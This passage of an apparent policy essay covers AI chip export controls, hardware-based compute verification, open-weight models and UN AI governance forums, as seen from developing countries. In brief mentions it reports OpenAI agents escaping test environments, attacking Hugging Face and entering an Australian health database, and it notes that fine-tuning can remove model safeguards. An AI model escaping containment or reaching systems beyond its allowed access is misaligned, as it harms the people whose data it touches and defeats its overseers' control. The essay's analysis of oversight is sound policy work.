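3. How much computing power do Chinese customers get? The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so 500 of them come to 7.9 million, which is below the limit.
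4. Does the company have other sites? If it also rents 400 H100s to a Chinese customer from a linked data centre in Indonesia, the total rises to 14.2 million and it needs a licence.
5. When did the service start? If it was already above the limit before 19 November 2026, the company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The company's suppliers have to ask the same questions, because the legal duty falls on anyone who exports or transfers the chips knowing how the data centre will use them. Having bought the chips years ago for another purpose does not exempt the company. If it first served Malaysian banks and then signed up a large Chinese customer, the change of use could require a licence.

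The company also needs a licence for any new advanced chips, even if it drops every Chinese customer, because it is in Malaysia and has no American parent. An American cloud company operating there does not need one for its own chips, as long as the exporter files the required reports. A local company that has broken no rule can therefore lose business to an American competitor in its own country.

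The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Nobody would train a frontier model that way, so the limit will also affect Chinese companies that want to adapt existing models or serve them to customers. But a higher limit would have been easier to evade, because a developer could split its work among several computing providers.

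Malaysia has so far chosen to help enforce the rule. It has told its data centres to comply and is preparing an advisory on companies that Washington has blacklisted. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warns that the restrictions could expose projects that depend on Chinese demand. Malaysia has its own reason to cooperate, because Washington has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. The United States has changed what Malaysia does, whereas the hardest test of influence is whether a state like Malaysia can change what a powerful state does.

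### Law, price and conditions

A country can lack compute for very different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some countries face a legal barrier. Johnson lists Iran, Libya and Sudan as arms-embargoed, and more money would not get them a licence. Morrison Foerster says the November rule restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries. In January 2025 these groups included Armenia and Azerbaijan, both middle-income.

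For Kenya, the barrier is mostly price. At roughly $30,000 each, 760 H100s cost about $23 million, excluding buildings and electricity. The $2.4 million that India set aside for "safe and trusted AI" would buy about 80. Renting is much cheaper for a state that only wants to test models. At the $2 to $3 an hour that many cloud companies charged for an H100 in 2025, eight chips would cost between $11,500 and $17,300 for a month. But a provider can cut off a rented service, as Microsoft did to the Indian refiner Nayara.

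Malaysia and Brazil can afford chips and can legally get them if they meet certain conditions, which they can do by checking who owns each customer and where each chip goes. Conditions may be the least bad of the three barriers because a state can act to meet them, but they can change suddenly. A Malaysian company that planned around the January 2025 caps, then around their withdrawal, had to revise its plans again in November 2026.

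In January 2026 the United States moved sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and requires buyers to screen remote users. Ten months later, a Brazilian company with no Chinese customers also needed a licence. Chinese and Brazilian companies may now both have to apply for the same chip, although the controls are aimed at China.

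### Who would inspect whom

Monitoring compute could also help states check one another's promises. If governments agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors could look for large runs by examining chips, electricity use or data centre records, without having to read a developer's code.

The most ambitious proposals would build the checks into the chip. Gomes describes FlexHEG, a design that puts a small security processor and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor records how much computing the chip does. Software can then combine the records from thousands of chips into a single statement, for example that a company trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing anything else about the model. Either the chip's owner or a group of states voting together could set the rules.

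Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most powerful models would run only on registered hardware, so that nobody could secretly copy them. And each chip would have to report regularly to an authority, or lose some of its capability until it did.

The last rule is the most worrying for a state that imports all its chips. If the authority is in Washington, a quarrel between governments could slow down a hospital's computers in Lagos. Gomes therefore proposes that regional authorities do the checking, under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Brazil and Argentina set a precedent in nuclear inspection. Since 1991 they have run a joint agency whose inspectors check each other's nuclear material alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so neither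 country has to leave inspection entirely to outsiders.

The table compares this proposal with the American rule and a planned Malaysian law. The law would use electricity consumption to find smuggled chips, according to Tom's Hardware (*Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*).

| Scheme | Who checks | Who is checked | Who would see the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule of November 2026 | Data centres and chip exporters | Their customers | Mainly the US Commerce Department |
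| Malaysia's planned law | Malaysian authorities | Data centres in Malaysia | Presumably the same authorities |
| Gomes's proposal | A module in the chip, then a regional authority | Anyone who does a large training run on new chips | The authority, in summary form |

Malaysia's method is cheap and needs no foreign permission, but it detects little. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 760 of them use about half a megawatt, or perhaps one megawatt with servers and cooling. That is 1% of the power of a 100-megawatt site and could easily be mistaken for normal variation. Electricity use also doesn't show who is renting the chips. Tom's Hardware cites the lack of physical audits as another weakness.

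Chip-based checks have bigger technical problems. Chips already in use would have few or none of the new features and will keep running for years. Gomes notes that most of today's secure computing works on ordinary processors, while GPUs are on average about 12 times faster for language models. A Kenyan official would also have to trust that the chip's own records were accurate. Checking them takes hardware specialists, who are at least as scarce as people who can test models.

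The larger problem is political, because so much of the computing capacity is in the United States and China that any serious inspection would take place mostly there. A regional authority in Africa would have very little to inspect, so its members would gain much more from seeing the results of inspections in Texas than from carrying out their own. Under the nuclear inspection system, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. If AI inspections followed the same rules, inspectors would examine Brazil thoroughly and the United States hardly at all.

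Gomes argues that the leading states would accept built-in checks because the alternative is conflicting national rules. That might persuade a chip company, but it is a weak reason for the American or Chinese government to let others verify its most valuable training runs.

### Do controls protect everyone?

The best argument for controls is that states with weak defences have the most to gain from them. If fewer groups can train or run a model that is good at breaking into banks, a bank in Nairobi is safer, even though Kenya had no part in writing the rules. On this view, it hardly matters that the controls are unfair, because weaker states still benefit from them, as a small country does when a large one secures its nuclear material.

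But the November rule only partly fits that description. Its stated purpose is to protect American security and foreign policy, and apart from an exemption for recommender systems, its restrictions depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese firm that rents 800 H100s to model crop diseases may need a licence, while a careless American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford. Chip controls may slow a rival's military, but they would not have prevented the incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health database, because OpenAI faces no such restrictions.

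The opposing argument is that controls make inequality permanent. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops it furthest. He focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. A country that can't train a model can still run a small version of someone else's on ordinary servers, so he argues that limits on such models would fall hardest on countries with no alternative. Their users would turn to foreign cloud services, unofficial copies or suppliers outside Western regulation, and nobody would monitor that use.

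Gomes admits that the same openness makes misuse easier. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. He replies that this also worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI let customers adapt it. This is true, but OpenAI can close a customer's account or stop offering the service, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

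His evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight is mixed. Chip smuggling clearly supports it. A survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools concerns office rules, so it is weak evidence about countries. The growth of Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million public models, might have happened without export controls. None of these examples comes from a country that restricted open models and then became less safe.

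Controls on chips make it harder for India or Brazil to build a large model, but they do little to stop a Kenyan hospital from running a small open one. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites, so poor countries get access to older capabilities fairly quickly. The cost of training frontier models has not fallen in the same way.

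If the November rule works, it may also leave middle-income states with fewer good open models a year or two from now, although they are not its target. Gomes's two main examples of useful open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.5, come from Chinese companies, the kind of customer the rule is meant to restrict. But DeepSeek trained R1 under earlier American restrictions, so the effect could be small.

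On balance, the safety argument is strongest for limits on the largest training runs that apply to every developer, including American ones. It is weaker for limits based on nationality, and weakest for limits on small models, because those limits would take the most away from countries like Kenya and stop few attackers.

### What minerals, energy and sites can buy

One deal shows that leverage over minerals can change American export controls. On 29 September 2025 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended its controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues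 One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November, six weeks after its introduction.

China could do this because it refines most of the world's rare earths, and buyers had no quick substitute. A single government could also cut off the supply, and it knew exactly which rule it wanted withdrawn. Few other states have all of these advantages, and Congo's cobalt gives it no similar leverage over AI chips.

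Malaysia had less leverage. In a trade agreement of October 2025, it promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States, in return for a 19% tariff and some exemptions. That promise gave up the threat that had worked for China. Thirteen months later, Malaysia was on the list of five countries whose chip imports need a licence. This doesn't prove that minerals are useless as leverage, because Malaysia had bargained over tariffs, not chips.

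Many countries can offer sites and energy, so if Malaysia asks too much, a developer can look at Thailand or Brazil. A host has the most power over projects that companies have already committed to. Thailand has used this power, asking operators to suspend 49 projects until it finishes a new law (Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts*). Once a data centre is built, its owner can't move it, which would normally strengthen the host further. But chips age within a few years and the next generation needs American approval, so the United States soon regains some of that power.

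Governments have mostly used these assets to get investment, jobs and lower tariffs. A host could ask for computing power, which would be more useful to its testers. If an American company wanted to build a site with 100,000 chips, the government could require it to reserve 1% of them, or 1,000 chips, for local universities and evaluators. That is far more than Kenya's testers would need to examine open models in Swahili. The company would give up very little, and because its parent is American, it would not need a licence under the November rule to import the chips. The host would still need the developer's permission to test a closed model, but it could make that permission a condition of the building permit too.

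## How far the new UN forums on AI repeat the cyber record

Brazil and Malaysia had no formal say in the American chip rule of November 2026 before it took effect. At the UN, however, every state could vote on who joined the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and every state can speak in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue was open to all members from the start, a step that took the cyber security talks 21 years. It may therefore repeat only the later years of those talks, when many states spoke and capacity-building advanced but the major powers changed little.

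### Who sits on the scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), experts answer an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40, and the Assembly appoints them. Governments can nominate people, but the Secretary-General only has to give those nominations "due consideration". Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation.

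Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the members come from all five UN regions. Under the nationality limit, the United States and China can together hold at most four places, although they account for about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. One co-chair must come from a developing country, and the panel elected the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs.

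However, panel members don't represent states, whereas South Africa held its seat in the 2010 cyber expert group as a state. Ressa, for example, doesn't speak for the Philippine government. The panel's reports also have to be "non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs left policy recommendations out of the first report, in July 2026, because they thought including them would politicise the evidence.

The UN panel gives states with few specialists a free summary of the research. Its September brief described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which an official in Nairobi could learn without access to OpenAI. But the panel's job is to assess existing research, so it can't test a model itself or make a developer release unpublished results.

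The Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 panel nominees. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US delegate calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the nominees by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

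Mexico and the G77 regretted that the appointments to the panel were put to a vote. But the vote allowed the appointments to go ahead despite the American objection, which could have blocked them under a consensus rule. Seventy-two UN members have no recorded vote. Some may have been absent, and others may not have wanted to offend the United States.

### What came out of Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is 84% of the UN's members. At most 92 states spoke at any session of the last cyber working group, but the two figures aren't comparable because attending a meeting is easier than speaking at it.

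Speaking time was scarce. The resolution limits the Dialogue to two days a year, or about 12 hours of meetings at the UN's usual pace. If all 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes each, they would have taken about eight of those hours. By comparison, recordings of the cyber working group total more than 279 hours over four years.

Santosh Sidgel, who runs a digital rights group in Nepal, attended the Global Dialogue with help from a project that funds wider participation. In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, Sidgel (2026) welcomes the large turnout from developing countries but says that their realities got comparatively little attention. These countries had more room to contribute during the six months of consultations beforehand. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that the consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions and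 that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

The main product of the Geneva session was an 18-page summary that the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. No government had to approve it, so if Kenya quotes it to the United States, the US government can reply that it reflects the views of two ambassadors. Russia could not say this if Kenya quoted the 2025 cyber report, because Russia accepted that text. The table compares the summary with other texts.

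| Text | Who wrote it | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber working group report (2025) | States, working from the chair's drafts | All participating states, by consensus | None |
| Panel's first report (2026) | The 40 experts | No government had to | None |
| Co-chairs' summary (2026) | Two ambassadors | No government had to | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Governments at India's AI summit | 92 countries by March 2026 | None |
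| "Common understandings" (due in 2027) | Governments, led by the next co-chairs | Those that agree to them | None expected |

A summary also has an advantage, because no state can veto a sentence in it. The co-chairs could record a view that most governments held and one rejected. They seem to have been cautious all the same. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract from the UN's technology office, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

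1. AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them takes investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

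None of these is about testing or limiting frontier models, although the Dialogue had a session on safety.

The next co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of holding talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These would be the Dialogue's first negotiated text. The first co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes.

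### India's turn as host

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 are separate from the UN. After Seoul and Paris, New Delhi hosted the fourth from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first in a developing country. The British meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. According to a policy brief by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, India organised its summit around seven themes. One was "secure and trusted AI", and the others included access to AI resources, training for workers and economic growth.

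India therefore passes the test of setting the agenda, although the subject was already shifting before it became host. The titles of the 2024 Seoul summit and the 2025 Paris summit had both left out "safety". A host's influence is also temporary. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027 and can choose different themes.

By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, which is not binding. The declaration also "takes note" of several other documents, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of safety tools and benchmarks. Diplomats use that phrase to acknowledge a document without endorsing it.

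Developers made voluntary promises in New Delhi on usage data and multilingual testing. They are supposed to report their progress through channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process, which is also voluntary. Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders did not mention that process in the texts they issued four months after the New Delhi promises. An Indian official will probably have to ask a developer directly whether it has improved its tests in Hindi.

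India's influence on the UN talks may last longer. The Dialogue's co-chairs held a round of consultations alongside the summit in New Delhi, so many poorer countries that had sent people there could take part without paying for another trip.

### A fund without money

The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres reported on voluntary ways to pay for it. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists options including bonds backed by future pledges, debt relief in return for spending on AI skills, and joint financing with development banks. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls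 for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026)).

In July Guterres told the Geneva session that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In late September Schoemaker still described the fund as "proposed". Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

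Divided evenly among the G77's 134 members, $3 billion comes to about $22 million each. The South Centre's low estimate for building a data centre in the Asia-Pacific region is $5 million to $6 million per megawatt, so each share would pay for a data centre of about four megawatts. The money would achieve much more if governments spent it on people who can test models.

The AI fund has started better than the voluntary fund in the cyber talks, since the Secretary-General has publicly supported it and named a sum. But it could face the same dispute over conditions, because the 2025 report suggests paying grants only when a country achieves agreed results.

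A cheaper scheme, a UN-supported network of training centres, has moved faster. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. Governments can nominate institutions they already have, without having to agree on who pays for everyone else.

### The review of the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 framework for digital cooperation, led to both the panel and the Dialogue. Governments will review the Compact in September 2027, and the resolution that founded the two bodies leaves the Assembly to decide then whether they continue. Specialists in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues noted that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more. If governments did not renew the Dialogue, the panel could still brief the Assembly but would lose the annual meeting at which it is supposed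 to present its reports.

The scope of the review is also undecided. The president of the General Assembly will appoint diplomats to run it. Schoemaker says it could be narrow, checking only progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, or wide, also covering bodies outside the UN that choose their own members, such as the network of AI safety institutes, China's World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica, an American-led group on the AI supply chain.

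Schoemaker prefers a wide review because it would let every affected state judge all these bodies by the same standards. Bangladesh, for instance, could use a forum where it has a vote to ask why the testing network has only ten members. But the review would cover connectivity, data, cyber security and AI at once, which is too much for a mission with two diplomats to follow. Schoemaker accepts this and says the UN must pay for delegations' expertise when it widens participation. Without that money, most of the extra influence might go to governments that already have specialists.

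### What the AI talks share with the cyber talks

Capacity-building is again developing countries' most widely shared demand. Governments ranked it first in the consultations before Geneva, while most other groups put safety first. A bloc can also agree on it without settling the issues that divide its members. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three international lawyers, found no reference to human rights in the statement of the G77 and China. Uruguay spoke for the G77 that month, but in its own statement it called for AI governance to rest on human rights law. The lawyers think the Dialogue could produce real commitments on only one theme, which is access to technology and the ability to govern it.

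Aneja and Gupta are more critical of this demand. They say the Dialogue is based on the assumption that more access to AI is good for poor countries, with no examination of who profits or whether the technology works well in development projects. This criticism is fair when a ministry buys a chatbot because a donor offers one, but it is less convincing when applied to training evaluators, because they could advise the ministry against the purchase.

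The disputes over procedure are familiar too. The G77 wants the Dialogue to keep a strong focus on governments, while Aneja and Gupta want a formal route for evidence from civil society to influence its findings. States had much the same argument over outside groups in both sets of cyber talks. The American request for a vote on the panel was also a dispute over procedure, although the United States' real objection was to the UN dealing with AI at all.

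Funding is short, as it was in the cyber talks. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support both bodies "within existing resources", and donors are encouraged to pay for travel. Delegates from poor countries may therefore depend on the same few governments as before. The South Centre wants later Dialogues to meet in developing countries, partly because visas for Geneva and New York are hard to get.

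The AI forums also leave out military uses, much as the major powers kept espionage and cyberwar largely out of the cyber talks. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a June draft of the resolution, mentioned only that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. By July a draft explicitly applied that limit to the panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept it. The drafts don't show who asked for the change.

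### Where the cyber record misleads

Private companies control frontier AI more than they control cyber operations. Governments carry out or tolerate many of the attacks that the cyber norms are meant to prevent, so the diplomats in the room represent those responsible. AI developers decide how to train a model and who can test it. They can attend the Dialogue, but they have no duty to answer a delegate's question there. Aneja and Gupta say the discussions seldom examined the companies' responsibility in a way that would let anyone hold them to account. The cyber record is therefore too optimistic a guide to AI, because persuading every government in the room may still leave the developer's conduct unchanged.

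Some leaders meet the companies elsewhere. The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in July 2026, has about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kazakhstan and executives from Nvidia, Google and Anthropic. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so safety tests in Hausa may not come up unless Nigeria raises them.

AI also changes faster. The scientific panel estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow about three- to sixfold in the ten months between the Geneva and New York sessions. Over four years, about as long as the last cyber working group lasted, it would grow more than a hundredfold even at the slower rate. A text that took that long to negotiate and referred to particular abilities would be out of date by the time it was adopted, so the cyber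 record makes detailed rules look more promising than they are for AI.

But states have set up a forum on AI faster than the cyber record would suggest. The first AI dialogue met 22 months after governments adopted the Compact, whereas six years passed between Russia's first resolution on information security and the first group of cyber experts. Interest in AI has also grown quickly. Five delegations mentioned it in the Assembly's annual debate four years ago, compared with 128 in September 2026.

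The rules would also apply to different actors. Under cyber norms, governments agree to restrain their own soldiers and spies, whereas under rules on frontier AI they would mostly agree to regulate companies, as they already do with medicines and aircraft. The cybercrime treaty, which deals with criminals, is much firmer than the norms, so most governments would probably accept a stronger text on AI than the cyber security talks suggest. But that text would achieve less than the talks suggest, because a country such as Kenya can obey a cyber norm by itself but needs American law to make an American developer follow a rule on training.

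The cyber record is also too hopeful because the American attitude to the AI forums is different. In the cyber talks the United States sponsored its own proposals and needed votes for them, so both camps had reason to court undecided states. It has no rival plan for a UN forum on AI. Aneja and Gupta write that the United States was absent from Geneva, though a White House adviser did speak there, mainly about adoption and economic growth. A government that doesn't want the forum to succeed has little reason to offer Kenya anything for its vote.

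### A two-thirds rule for the AI dialogue

Suppose Belmora, an invented lower-middle-income country, wants the common understandings of 2027 to include a sentence saying that developers should publish safety test results for every language in which they sell a model. Suppose also that most governments like the idea but the United States objects. The founding resolution calls for governments to agree but contains no voting rule. The co-chairs would probably look for consensus, fail to get it and leave the sentence out.

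Belmora then proposes a version of Brazil's 2021 amendment from the cybercrime talks, which would let two-thirds of the states present and voting decide if every effort to reach consensus fails. With 140 states voting yes or no, 94 could adopt the sentence and 47 could block it. The United States found only one ally in the vote on the panel. It would probably find more against a rule on commercial products, but 47 votes would be a lot to gather.

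The co-chairs presumably couldn't introduce this rule themselves, so Belmora would need a General Assembly resolution. Keeping disputed points separate from the rest of the text would also help. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate. If Belmora's sentence were in an annex, states could vote on it without putting the whole text at risk.

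A two-thirds rule would have the opposite effect in the Dialogue from the one it had in 2021. The alternative then was a simple majority, so Brazil's amendment made decisions harder to reach and reassured the Americans and Europeans, who stayed in the talks. The likely alternative in the Dialogue is consensus, so a two-thirds rule would make decisions easier to reach and remove the American veto. The United States might respond by leaving. That would harm the other states less than it would have in 2021, because the United States already rejects the forum, but the text would have even less effect on the country where many of the developers are.

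A two-thirds rule would also change who Belmora has to persuade. Belmora could do without the United States, whose agreement it needs under consensus, but it would need many of the states that usually sit between the camps, such as India, Nigeria and Indonesia. They might accept a sentence about languages, but a limit on the size of training runs would probably still fail because it would split them.

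Belmora could already get a vote another way, by putting its sentence in an ordinary General Assembly resolution, which would probably need only a simple majority. The Dialogue's advantage is that its common understandings go straight into the review of the Compact, where governments will decide what the UN does next.

Under any voting rule, the sentence asking developers to publish their test results would still be a recommendation, so no developer would have to comply. A voting rule also wouldn't bring military AI into the Dialogue or raise money for a fund that depends on voluntary contributions. If a developer did publish its results, Belmora would need someone who could tell whether the tests were any good. If the developer refused, Belmora's health ministry could still make publication a condition of buying the model, but it could do that without a UN vote.
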